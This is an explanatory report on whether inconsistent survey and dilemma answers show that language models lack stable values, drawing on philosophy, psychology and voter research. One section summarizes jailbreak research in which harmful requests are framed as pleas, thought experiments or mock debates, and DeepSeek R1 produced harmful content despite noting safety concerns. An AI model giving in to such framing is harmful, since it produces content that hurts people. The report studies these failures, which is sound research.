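# Do Inconsistent Answers Show That Language Models Lack Stable Values?

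## What it means for a model to have a value, and how its answers vary

Researchers have given large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and personality questionnaires to find out what they favor. Some researchers conclude from the answers that a particular model has values, for example, that it ranks equality above tradition or the lives of one country's people above another's. But the answers often change when someone rewords the question, lists the options in a different order, sets the question inside another task, or asks again.

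A model's answers are unstable when they change even though the question's meaning stays the same or only its setting changes. Researchers disagree about what this instability means. On the no-stable-value view, unstable answers reflect the test or the prompt, and the model has no value for them to reveal. On the trait reading, they are noisy signs of one lasting disposition. On the state reading, they express different values, each belonging to a context, a conversation or a persona (a character, with its own manner and outlook, that a model takes on). All three are positions on attribution, which is the claim, true or false, that a model has a certain value. The evidence comes from elicitation, which is getting a model to express a value by asking it questions or giving it choices.

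### How one prompt yields many answers

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights, that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this as P(token<sub>i</sub> | token<sub>1</sub>, …, token<sub>i−1</sub>). The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across trillions of words of text and code, which produces a base model that continues text well but is bad at holding a conversation. Post-training on sample conversations and human rankings of responses then turns it into a chatbot.

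Chance enters when the software picks an answer from the network's probabilities. Suppose someone asks whether euthanasia is morally acceptable, yes or no, and the network gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.4. Software that samples in those proportions will print "Yes" about six times in ten. A setting called the temperature, T, widens or narrows the gap between the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.2 the same network prints "Yes" about 88% of the time, and as T approaches zero, that share approaches 100%. A tester can therefore make a model seem more or less consistent without changing the network. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, warn that sampling at high temperature can inflate inconsistency because it makes the model produce tokens it would normally avoid.

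A model's weights stay fixed from one conversation to the next, so something lasting does lie behind its answers. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes dispositional attitudes, such as a belief that a person keeps while asleep, from occurrent ones, which are active at a given moment. In a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional attitudes, and the activations (the temporary pattern of activity that a prompt produces) would encode occurrent ones. If a model has a lasting value, then, the place to look for it is the weights. But the same weights produce different activations for different prompts, and fixed weights could encode one value, several conflicting ones, or none.

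### What counts as a value

Psychologists mostly define values as lasting. *Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023) quotes Milton Rokeach's 1973 definition of values as "enduring beliefs" that one way of acting, or one final condition of life, is preferable to its opposite. Shalom Schwartz, whose theory is the most widely used in the field, adds that values "transcend specific actions and situations", one of six features he lists in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023). Honesty can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas a norm or an attitude usually concerns one kind of act or object. People also rank their values by importance and act on the trade-offs between them.

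Values can still change. Bardi and Goodwin point out in *Dual Route to value change* that Rokeach called them only "relatively stable", and Steinert describes research in which people who moved to another country developed values closer to those of their new home. The weight a person gives a value also varies with how relevant it is to the situation. Steinert describes a value as a tendency that varies within a range.

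Philosophers more often ask what it is to value something. Svavarsdóttir (2020) describes valuing as an attitude that grounds dispositions to feel, to be moved and to deliberate that are stable "across time and circumstances". For Scheffler (2010), valuing something involves believing that it is good, being susceptible to emotions about it, sensing that those emotions are fitting, and being ready to treat considerations about it as reasons. Lewis (1989) proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. That definition sets no minimum duration, so on its face a person could value something for just an afternoon.

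Researchers who study language models have largely followed the psychologists. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, define a model's values as a "latent and stable preference structure" that its judgments reflect across diverse contexts. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, avoid committing to a list of values but assume that consistency is necessary for having a value.

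The dispute is therefore partly about what "value" means. If a value must hold across situations, then a preference that appears only when a model writes news articles is not a value, however firm it is there. On Lewis's formula, it might be. From here on, this report uses a definition close to Schwartz's: a value is a lasting tendency, shown across many choices, to treat some things as better or more important than others. This definition deliberately leaves out emotion and belief, because Scheffler's conditions might rule out language models at once for reasons unrelated to whether their answers vary.

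Even with the word "value" defined, a model's values are hard to infer from its answers. A view on euthanasia is an attitude in Schwartz's sense, and several values can feed into it: self-direction, care for people who suffer, respect for tradition. Schwartz calls it hazardous to infer a person's value priorities from answers to specific opinion items. His example is a well-known four-item scale that sorts survey respondents into "materialists" and "post-materialists". When researchers replaced the item about fighting rising prices with one about creating jobs, the number of materialists changed substantially, and whether it rose or fell depended on whether inflation or unemployment was the main problem at the time. Few would conclude that those respondents had no values. A model's shifting answer on one issue is likewise indirect evidence about any more general tendencies it has.

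### The kinds of variation

Moore and colleagues use the example question "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" The question is contested, meaning that informed people disagree on it, unlike the settled question of whether murder is wrong. A model's answer to the euthanasia question can change in at least six ways.

| What varies | With the euthanasia question | Same meaning? | A reason to answer differently? |
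|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The identical prompt, run again | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" | Yes, if the rewording is careful | No |
| Option order | "No" comes before "Yes" | Yes | No |
| Answer format | A free paragraph replaces a yes-or-no choice | Nearly | Sometimes, since a paragraph has room for conditions |
| Task context | The model must take a side while writing a news article | The question does, the job differs | Possibly |
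| Pressure in conversation | The user objects to the first answer | Yes | Only if the objection contains an argument or new information |

Repeated sampling is the clearest case of varying answers. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times on each query at a temperature of 0.2. The models were highly consistent on mathematics, but they gave inconsistent answers to over half of the queries in a subjective task, predicting the emoji for a tweet. That task requires judgment but hardly involves values, so the result applies to questions about euthanasia only by analogy.

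Someone has to judge whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Moore and colleagues checked their English paraphrases by hand and removed three of the 657 on controversial topics. One of the three changed a question about whether the government *should* provide a path to citizenship into one about whether doing so is its *responsibility*. The difference is larger between asking whether euthanasia is morally wrong and asking whether it should be legal, since a person can oppose it morally but think it should be legal.

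How much a faithful paraphrase changes a model's answer seems to depend on the material. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) summarizes research in which rewording a statement from the Political Compass Test, a short political questionnaire, sometimes flipped the model's verdict. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports much steadier results from detailed clinical cases put to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rewording changed the decision in under 9% of trials on average, statistically no different from the 3% that changed on a retest with the original wording. The rate rose sharply only when the researchers reversed the ethical content of the case. Similarly, in *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), prompt wording moderately affected the values that models reported of themselves but hardly affected their decisions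 in concrete scenarios. Perhaps wording matters less in a full scenario because the details leave less open to interpretation.

The order of the answer options should not affect a model's answers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested this on models that had been further trained, for the study, on texts expressing opinions. The test reversed the order of the answers but kept the labels running from 1 to k. In most cases, the apparent effect of the opinion training then reversed direction, as though the models had learned to favor a number instead of an opinion. Other instruction-tuned models in the study also depended on option order. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian leanings, found little effect on overall scores. Reversing the options raised the average closed-form score by only 0.03, and models' scores under the two orders correlated at 0.93. The two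 findings are compatible because averages like these can stay nearly the same while individual answers change in both directions.

The remaining kinds of variation may give a model a reason to answer differently. A forced choice about euthanasia makes the model pick one of two options, with no way to abstain, so it can't answer "yes, but only for terminally ill adults who ask for it". If a model picks "No" but defends that conditional position in a paragraph, the forced choice may have hidden its view. A paragraph that argues for euthanasia without conditions would be harder to reconcile with the "No".

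Task context, the job a model is doing when it makes a choice, is harder to classify. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked models to choose between countries (which has the better vibes, which is more democratic) either with no task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. In the one model they also tested with smaller changes, Llama-3.3-70B, switching context produced a statistically significant shift in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), while paraphrase did so in 3 of 30 and temperature in 8 of 150. The gap is wide, although the paraphrase figure rests on few comparisons. Its meaning is less clear, because a vlog script is written in the user's voice, and a writer with firm convictions might well put different opinions into it than into a news report. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate a change in the model's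 preferences from a change in its guess about what the user wants.

Similarly, when a model changes its answer under pressure from a user, the change may or may not be justified. If the user replies that legal euthanasia might push frail patients toward a death they do not want, a model that revises its answer may be doing what a reasonable person would do. But if the user only writes "Are you sure?" and the model reverses itself, nothing in the exchange justified the change.

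### Level, situation and error

Personality psychologists have a compact way to sort such variation, which they developed during a long argument over whether conduct depends more on the person or on the situation. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, draw on that work for a study of people and simulated people, and write behavior as

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

Here Y is the observed answer, τ (tau) a stable level, s(X) the response to the situation X, and ε (epsilon) noise. For example, if we score "yes" to euthanasia as 1 and "no" as 0, a language model might answer "yes" 70% of the time across all the situations of interest, but 55% of the time when writing news. Then τ is 0.70 and s(news) is −0.15. If one run of the news prompt gives "no", ε is −0.55, since 0.70 − 0.15 − 0.55 = 0. If the next gives "yes", ε is +0.45. Over many runs, ε averages out to zero.

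A tester can therefore average out ε by repeating one prompt, and estimate s(X) by changing the situation. Option-order effects are repeatable, so strictly they belong in s(X), but the order of the options gives the model no reason to change its answer, and testers commonly treat these effects as error and average over both orders. And τ depends on which situations the tester includes in the average. A bare question with no task attached cannot serve as the neutral baseline. When Trhlik and colleagues had models rank outcomes such as lives saved or money gained, the bare question was the second most divergent of their five settings.

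A number for τ also does not prove that a model has a value in the ordinary sense, because any series of answers has an average, even answers chosen by coin toss. To count as a value in that sense, τ has to explain something, for instance by predicting choices that were not used to calculate it.

### The argument from instability

The case against stable values has a simple form:

1. A system has a value only if it expresses that value stably.
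2. Language models do not express values stably.
3. Therefore language models do not have stable values.

Millière and Buckner report a parallel argument about belief, which treats answers that change across prompts as evidence against stable belief-like states. The argument is valid as long as "stably" means the same thing in both premises, and much of the disagreement is about whether it does. Premise 1 also doesn't specify how much stability is enough, and hardly anyone demands perfect consistency of people.

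Defenders of the no-stable-value view accept both premises. They regard τ as only a calculated number and attribute the answers to the prompt and the test. Some can support premise 1 with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if its behavior is well explained by supposing that it does, because erratic answers are hard to explain in this way.

On the trait reading, premise 1 is false if it concerns single answers, because a lasting disposition can produce a steady average even when individual answers vary. If "expression" means the pattern over many answers, a defender of the trait reading can accept premise 1 and deny premise 2. Moore and colleagues took a related approach. They assumed that having a value requires consistency, measured it, and found large models about as consistent as their human participants or more so.

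Defenders of the state reading accept premise 2 for answers from different contexts. They reject premise 1 if it requires a value to be expressed the same way everywhere, because they attribute values to s(X) and think a value needs to hold only within its own context or persona. If a value must by definition last across situations, they can even accept the conclusion about the model as a whole. They would add that the model may still have firm priorities while writing a news article or speaking as a particular character.

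## The case that instability rules out stable values

Anyone who holds that a model has no stable value must explain why its changing answers don't just mean that the value is hard to detect. Interpretationists can answer that having a desire consists in behaving in ways that the desire explains, so if no desire explains a system's behavior, the system has no hidden desire either.

### From behavior to desires

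The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the approach in *Intentional Systems* (1971) with the example of a chess computer. An opponent who can't follow the machine's program or trace its circuits can still predict its moves by assuming that it wants checkmate and has information about the board, then working out the most reasonable move. Dennett went further in *True Believers* (1981), where he argued that a system really has a belief if that belief is part of the most predictive interpretation of its behavior.

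Desires and beliefs have to be attributed together, because neither predicts what someone will do on its own. In a passage that Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) quote in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Robert Stalnaker defines the two together, so that to want something is to be inclined to do what would produce it if one's beliefs were true. Donald Davidson, another leading interpretationist, explained actions with the same pairing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of someone who flips a switch because they want the light on and believe that the switch controls it. A single flip fits many other pairings, since the person might be testing the bulb, so an interpreter needs a wider pattern of conduct to choose among them. Davidson held that the less coherent that pattern is, the less determinate the person's thoughts are. On this approach, a value would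 be a standing desire that makes sense of choices in many situations.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that to explain behavior well, an attribution must yield accurate predictions that cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. For example, the idea that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy to use but has almost no predictive power, since nobody can tell when the apple has this desire except by watching it fall.

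By these criteria, unstable answers could defeat an attribution. Suppose a tester asks a model the euthanasia question 100 times and lists "Yes" first in half of the runs. If the model always picks the first option, the hypothesis that it approves of euthanasia correctly predicts only 50 answers. The rule "it picks whatever comes first" predicts all 100 and is just as easy to use, so an interpretationist has no reason to attribute approval. Another model might answer "Yes" 90% of the time when "Yes" comes first and 70% of the time when it comes second. Option order affects this model too, but the hypothesis of approval predicts 80 of its answers, while the first-option rule predicts only 60.

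If a model always picks the first option, we could still attribute a desire to it by saying that it approves of euthanasia whenever "Yes" comes first, but this only restates the pattern that the tester has already found. Dennett's example of a lectern illustrates the problem. We can describe a lectern as a rational agent that believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. But we already knew that it would, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit.

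The interpretationist argument against stable values therefore runs:

1. A model has a value only if attributing that value helps to explain and predict its choices.
2. An attributed value does this only if the model's choices keep serving it when irrelevant details change.
3. The choices of language models turn on irrelevant details, such as wording and option order.
4. So no single value explains their choices, and they have no stable values.

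Step 3 supports the argument's conclusion only if the instability is both widespread and deep, because interpretationists expect some failures of prediction even from people. Dennett observes that when a person does something surprising, we first suppose that they lacked some information or had different priorities, and we stop explaining them by beliefs and desires only in extreme cases. Lederman and Mahowald argue similarly about language models. If a model invents the detail that a professor named Lu teaches at Harvard, attributing that belief to it still helps us predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its further answers about Lu were radically inconsistent, the attribution would stop being useful, and if its answers to all questions were like that, an interpretationist would conclude that it had no beliefs at all.

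### Why the problem reaches beyond interpretationism

Goldstein and Levinstein consider two reasons to doubt that language models have beliefs and desires. The first is that producing text may give a model too little scope for action. They think there are good replies to this, since people also do a great deal through text and some models control robots or write software. The second is instability, which they call "potentially the most serious threat" to attributing beliefs and desires to language models. Citing Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who describe chatbots as playing roles, they note that a slight change in a question can lead a model to behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as using many different means to promote one goal. They sketch two replies, that each conversation produces a separate agent or that the varying outputs serve one underlying goal such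 as pleasing the user, but endorse neither.

Looking inside the model might avoid the problem. Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a belief is an inner state that represents something and plays the right causal role in the system. Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models have such representations. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to predict the state of the board from the model's activations. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, which suggests that the model tracked the state of the board.

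But a model can represent a board without wanting to win. A representation counts as a belief or a desire only if it also guides behavior in the right way, and Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether it can if it doesn't guide behavior stably across prompts. Suppose a researcher found a pattern of activity that encodes disapproval of euthanasia. If that pattern controlled the answer when "No" came first but had no effect when "Yes" came first, a representationalist would hesitate to call it disapproval. Goldstein and Levinstein still think that representationalists have an easier task than interpretationists, who have only the behavior to go on, because researchers can inspect every part of a model and may yet discover what its representations do.

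Some of the behavior is consistent, however. Goldstein and Levinstein point to coding agents, which break a large objective into smaller ones, write code, run tests and change their approach when a plan fails. Over a long task, this looks like steady pursuit of a goal. But the user supplies the goal, so this persistence is better evidence that a model can keep pursuing a goal than that it has lasting priorities of its own. It is still evidence against any claim that instability affects everything a model does.

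### Shallow tendencies from alignment training

In post-training, developers try to give models lasting priorities by rewarding answers that people judge helpful, honest and harmless. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that this training reinforces only shallow behavioral dispositions, or tendencies to respond suitably to the kinds of prompts used in training. He argues that it doesn't give models a capacity for normative deliberation, the ability to notice that two norms conflict, weigh them in the case at hand, and act on the result.

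Millière's evidence comes from attacks that set one norm against another. An attacker wraps a harmful request in a plea for help, a thought experiment or a mock debate, so that helpfulness becomes more prominent in the prompt than harmlessness. The model then tends to follow whichever disposition the prompt activates most strongly. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers, sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning and produced the harmful content anyway. In another test, Millière asked it for a hateful tirade against philosophers and told it to first consider, in a marked-off passage, whether writing one would violate its guidelines. The model concluded that it should refuse, wrote out the tirade sentence by sentence to assess it, and then refused in its final reply.

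Millière acknowledges that people fall for manipulation too, particularly under time pressure or when they fail to notice a conflict, but people can deliberate, and can learn to do so more reliably when the stakes are high. Millière also sees promise in an OpenAI method that trains models to reason about written safety policies. It reduced failures in the company's o1 model, though 28% of attacks still succeeded against o1 on a benchmark that used the most effective techniques. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates are out of date for current systems.

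The prompt can reverse a model's ranking of two norms. A model that puts harmlessness first in a plain request and helpfulness first in a sob story has no fixed ranking of the two. This is stronger evidence against stable values than sensitivity to option order, because it concerns priorities that developers deliberately trained. But the model may still have values, since even a shallow disposition is a disposition, and both norms may steadily influence its responses to the great majority of ordinary requests. Attackers also search for prompts that work, so their successes show how a disposition can fail but not how often it does. Millière concludes that models lack a capacity to resolve conflicts between norms, which they need for safety. One can accept this and still hold that models have values but apply them badly.

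### When the format matters more than the country

The most direct evidence for step 3 comes from survey research. Röttger and colleagues warned in 2024 that models answer questions about values differently depending on how the questions are put. For example, a model can respond one way when asked directly whether it supports a policy and another way when given a scenario involving that policy. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) built on that work in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asking whether surveys can establish a model's "cultural alignment", or how closely its answers match the prevailing views of a particular country.

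Khan and colleagues tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. For the main experiments they set the temperature to zero and averaged three runs of each query, so random sampling can explain little of what they found. The models answered 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each on a four-point scale, and the researchers changed only the format. In one comparison they reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "Not at all important" instead of "Very important". In the other they asked for either the number of an option or its full text.

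Both changes shifted the answers of all five models. Khan and colleagues rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with the differences between the 15 countries in the data, which had a standard deviation of 0.114. Changing the format often shifted answers by more than that. Two researchers who used different formats might therefore place the same model near different countries.

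On a four-point scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, neighboring answers are 0.333 apart, so the benchmark of 0.114 is only about a third of one step. An average shift of that size could come from many moves between "agree" and "strongly agree", which hardly affect what value one would attribute, or from fewer complete reversals, which do affect it. The benchmark also measures how much countries differ, not how much one person's answers change when a survey's format changes. Khan and colleagues chose several of their manipulations because survey researchers know that people respond to them. Still, some of the sensitivity seems peculiar to models. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) cites research in which typos and scrambled letters, which people are known to ignore, significantly changed models' answers to survey questions.

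A model might answer surveys erratically but choose consistently on a practical task. Khan and colleagues tested this with simulated hiring. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters as pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, along psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. The models then rated 100 pairs for each dimension, while the researchers varied the test in four ways.

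| What changed in the hiring task | Smallest and largest effect | Dimensions with a significant change |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 0.025 to 0.168 | 3 of 6 |
| Explaining the rating first or not | 0.015 to 0.770 | 3 of 6 |
| A scale of four, five or six points | 0.031 to 0.088 | 5 of 6 |
| Role: hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064 to 0.367 | 3 of 6 |

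The effects in the top two rows are differences between two averages, and those in the bottom two are spreads among three averages, so effects can be compared only within each pair of rows. The 0.114 benchmark doesn't apply to any of them because Khan and colleagues calculated it from the opinion surveys.

In both halves of the table, the largest effects came from the less trivial change. Altering the number of points on the scale, which gives a model no good reason to change its answer, never had an effect above 0.088. Asking for an explanation first had effects of up to 0.770, but a model that compares two letters before rating them may have better grounds for its rating than one that answers at once. Khan and colleagues picked roles that they thought should not lead to different opinions of a letter's quality, but applicants and hiring managers want different things from a letter. The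 instability was also uneven. Ratings on power distance, which concerns the acceptance of hierarchy, changed significantly only with the number of scale points, and only by 0.046. Preferences between cover letters are also, at best, indirect evidence of a model's values.

Khan and colleagues ran two further tests. In the first, they found that a respondent's positions on one or two cultural dimensions barely predict its positions on the rest. This was as true of the human data from 65 countries as of the models, so it can't count against models' values without also counting against people's. In the second, they prompted models to answer as people from particular countries would. With a standard prompt, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other, and with an optimized prompt they were 1.94 times as far. The models imitated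 people poorly, but a respondent with firm values of its own might do so too.

### A preference that disappeared

Khan and colleagues also reexamined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues, who had reported, based on forced choices, that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare every pair of the same 11 countries in both directions, three times, at a temperature of 1.0. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model again favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the midpoint in every comparison, and all 11 countries scored 0.50.

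The ranking of nationalities failed to replicate once the model could express indifference. The two studies aren't exactly comparable, because Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates between lives from a fitted utility curve, while Khan and colleagues averaged ratings. But the result is a serious problem for anyone who reads the ranking as a deep bias. Someone who values all lives equally but is forced to choose between them must choose on some basis, however slight, and many such choices could look like a ranking.

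The case study is much weaker evidence for the no-stable-value view. A model that chooses neutrality every time, even at a temperature that allows its answers to vary, is behaving very consistently. A firm commitment to equality would produce this pattern, but so might a habit, learned in training, of declining to take sides on sensitive subjects, even if the model had a real bias underneath. The two explanations differ on what the model would choose if it had no neutral option and didn't recognize the subject as sensitive. The experiment doesn't show which is right, but neither implies that nothing stable lies behind the answers.

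Oh and Demberg found that a model's apparent moral preferences can be an artifact of how the choices are labeled. Kazuhiro Takemoto had earlier given models thousands of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one group or another, and had inferred preferences from their answers, such as saving humans over pets. Oh and Demberg replicated the results for a small model, Llama 2 7B, and then changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The model's decisions changed, often to the opposite. They also found that Takemoto's procedure had distributed the groups unevenly between the labels. If the option that spares the young appears as "Case 1" in 60% of dilemmas, a model that always answers "Case 1" will seem to favor the young. When Oh and Demberg balanced the data, some models no longer showed any significant preference on several dimensions and seemed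 to choose at random. Yet the models remained highly accurate, whatever the prompt, in cases where no values conflicted.

### From a bad instrument to nothing to measure

These experiments give good reason to distrust many published claims about what models value. They alone do not show that models lack stable values, because a poor instrument can give inconsistent readings of something stable. A bathroom scale, for example, can show different weights on carpet and tile even when the person's weight has not changed.

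Patrick Suppes, a philosopher who had run experiments on decision making with Davidson, defended measuring hidden mental quantities in similar terms. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* (1985), he saw little difference between inferring the probabilistic structure of someone's beliefs and inferring that of radioactive decay. Nobody can observe either directly, and both take elaborate experiments to establish. No one can predict when a particular atom will decay, but the substance has a stable rate of decay.

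The comparison with radioactive decay supports the claim that a model has a stable value if the model answers "Yes" to the euthanasia question in about 70% of runs regardless of format. It supports that claim much less if the rate is 90% with one option order and 20% with the other, the kind of variation that Khan and colleagues and Oh and Demberg report. A physicist who found that the decay rate depended on the order of the columns in the lab notebook would suspect the procedure. So anyone who claims that a real value lies behind such answers needs independent evidence of it, just as the person on the faulty scale can point to a better one.

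The view that language models lack stable values also needs evidence, since it is a positive claim that such values don't exist. One way to support it would be to show that the tests could detect a stable value if a model had one. The experiments suggest that they can't do this reliably, because a survey whose results change with the direction of its scale is probably as likely to miss a modest but real value as to indicate one that doesn't exist.

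A defender can instead say that having a value is just having a certain pattern of behavior. The analogy with weight then fails, because a person's weight is not just a pattern in the readings of scales. Dennett takes this position on hard cases, such as people who seem to hold contradictory beliefs or to deceive themselves. He thinks there may be no fact of the matter about exactly which beliefs such a person has, whereas a strong realist would insist that the person has particular beliefs that our methods of interpretation can't discover.

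But this premise isn't enough either. Interpretationists look for a pattern in everything a system does, and multiple-choice survey answers are a small and rather odd part of what language models do. The pattern can also be real without settling every detail. Dennett notes that we can't predict a stock trader's exact purchases but may be very confident that the trader won't buy utilities today. Likewise, we might be able to predict a model's broader priorities even if we can't predict its position on a four-point scale. Someone who argues that models lack stable values therefore has to show that most of a model's choices are unstable, including those in realistic tasks, and that no broader priority predicts them.

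None of these researchers establishes that language models lack stable values. Khan and colleagues come closest when they describe models' outputs as largely constructed in response to the method of elicitation. Yet they allow that stability may hold in specific circumstances, and they say they have not shown that evaluations of cultural alignment are fundamentally invalid. Their evidence also comes from 2024 models. The more recent models that were given detailed clinical cases rarely changed their decisions when the cases were reworded, although the difference in material rules out a direct comparison. Goldstein and Levinstein supply the philosophical premise but leave the empirical one open. They call for research on how stable models' behavior is across many kinds of prompts, and suggest testing whether a model keeps the same strategy in a game when the experimenter describes the game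 differently.

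## The case that a stable disposition lies beneath varying answers

Political scientists argued over a similar problem with voters. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, studied a panel survey that put the same policy questions to the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. According to the biographical article *Philip Converse*, answers on some issues were so inconsistent over two and four years that people seemed to be responding almost at random. Converse argued that if ordinary people had belief systems of their own, even idiosyncratic ones that didn't match those of politicians, their views would at least have stayed the same. He took the instability as a sign that many people had no real attitude on these issues, which is the no-stable-value view applied to people. In a 1970 essay, he called their answers "non-attitudes".

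Christopher Achen replied in 1975, in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, that ambiguous questions could produce the same instability. For example, a person with a settled opinion who is asked whether the government should do more about housing might think of public housing in one interview and mortgage subsidies in the next. When Achen corrected for this kind of error statistically, people's attitudes looked much more stable.

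Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, reduced measurement error by averaging each person's answers to many questions on one broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy. The more questions they averaged, the more stable people's positions became, until they were nearly as stable as party identification, one of the steadiest political attitudes. The averages also explained people's votes for president much better than single answers did. If the answers were meaningless, averaging them would not have explained votes any better.

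Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, found the same effect of averaging among 475 Americans interviewed in both 1972 and 1976. They measured the correlation between people's answers in the two years, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position and 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second. The correlation averaged 0.43 for a single economic question, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, and was 0.61 for a scale combining four such questions. For party identification, the correlation is typically 0.75 to 0.85.

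### What averaging removes

The Spearman–Brown formula shows how quickly averaging removes error. Suppose that each answer is the sum of a stable part, which all the items share, and a random error. If two items typically correlate at r, the stable part accounts for a share r of the variance in single answers and the error for 1 − r. Averaging k answers leaves the stable part as it is and divides the variance of the error by k. The reliability of the average, meaning the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between those tested, is therefore

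r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Suppose researchers give many language models a set of value questions whose answers correlate with one another at 0.3. Then 70% of the variance in a single answer is error. But an average of 10 answers has a reliability of 3/3.7, or about 0.81, and an average of 20 has a reliability of 6/6.7, or about 0.90. So a model's individual answers can look erratic even though its overall score is dependable. This is the main statistical support for the trait reading.

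Coin tosses also have an average, but they don't correlate with each other, so r is 0 and the formula gives a reliability of 0 no matter how many we average. If two models answer at random, one might say "yes" to 46 of the first 100 questions and the other to 54, but their order is as likely as not to reverse on the next 100. A defender of the trait reading therefore has to show that the differences between models recur on new questions.

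In real surveys, averaging more questions also raises the correlation by less than the formula predicts. If the four economic questions from the 1970s had been interchangeable measures of one unchanging attitude, a correlation of 0.43 for one question would have implied about 0.75 for the average of four. The actual figure was 0.61. Either people's opinions changed over the four years, or each question partly measured a separate opinion. In a more recent panel with 10 questions, Freeder and colleagues found that averaging all of them raised the correlation by only about 0.2, and the last five questions contributed a quarter of that increase. A test that averages a model's answers on euthanasia, taxes and immigration may likewise combine several largely unrelated tendencies.

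The formula also assumes that errors are random. Suppose a model would say "yes" to euthanasia 60% of the time, but listing an option first makes the model 20 percentage points more likely to pick it. It then says "yes" 80% of the time when "Yes" comes first and 40% when it comes second. A tester who always lists "Yes" first will get closer to 80% as they add runs, and become more confident in the wrong figure. Using each order in half the runs gives the right figure, 60%.

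A bias toward the first option can make a test look more reliable. If some models favor the first option more than others do, and the answer that expresses the value always comes first, the bias raises the correlations between items and can be mistaken for a shared value. Balancing the orders prevents this, but a model that always picks the first option then scores 50%, the same as one that answers at random or one that finds the arguments evenly matched. Testers can distinguish the first case from the other two only if they also report the results for each order separately.

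### Whether the noise is in the question or the respondent

Freeder and colleagues raise the more basic objection that averaging reduces random noise from any source. If people's opinions themselves fluctuate at random, averaging will make them look stable, just as it would if the questions were vague. A higher correlation therefore can't show that Achen was right and Converse was wrong.

To separate the two explanations, Freeder and colleagues compared people who had answered identical questions. They found that stability depended heavily on whether people knew where the parties or candidates stood, whereas vague wording should have affected nearly everyone if it caused most of the instability. In the 1972–76 panel, the correlation for the four-question scale was 0.88 among people who placed the candidates correctly relative to each other on all four issues, and 0.36 among those who did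 so on none of them. Across six such comparisons in the United States and Britain, the correlations averaged 0.82 and 0.34. They concluded that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

The same person also tended to hold steadier views on issues where they knew the parties' positions than on issues where they didn't. A language model might likewise have stable values on some subjects and none on others, in which case a single verdict on whether it has values would be too coarse. Steady views didn't necessarily reflect much thought, since some people may have simply adopted their party's positions.

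The dispute about voters continues. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* analyzes panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s with a method that separates people's opinions from the effects of how the questions were asked. It reports surprisingly stable preferences in all three periods, including among less politically sophisticated people. The research on voters shows that unstable single answers are weak evidence that no attitude exists, but it doesn't settle whether stable attitudes usually lie beneath them.

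The political scientist John Zaller's account of voters may suit language models better than either side's. As Freeder and colleagues describe it, people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer interviewers from whichever ones come to mind. Their answers vary, but the pool of considerations may be stable and lean in one direction. Similarly, a language model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 on one prompt has a stable lean on that prompt, even though any two sampled answers may disagree. It is harder to establish whether the lean persists when the prompt changes.

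### Fitting a ranking to a model's choices

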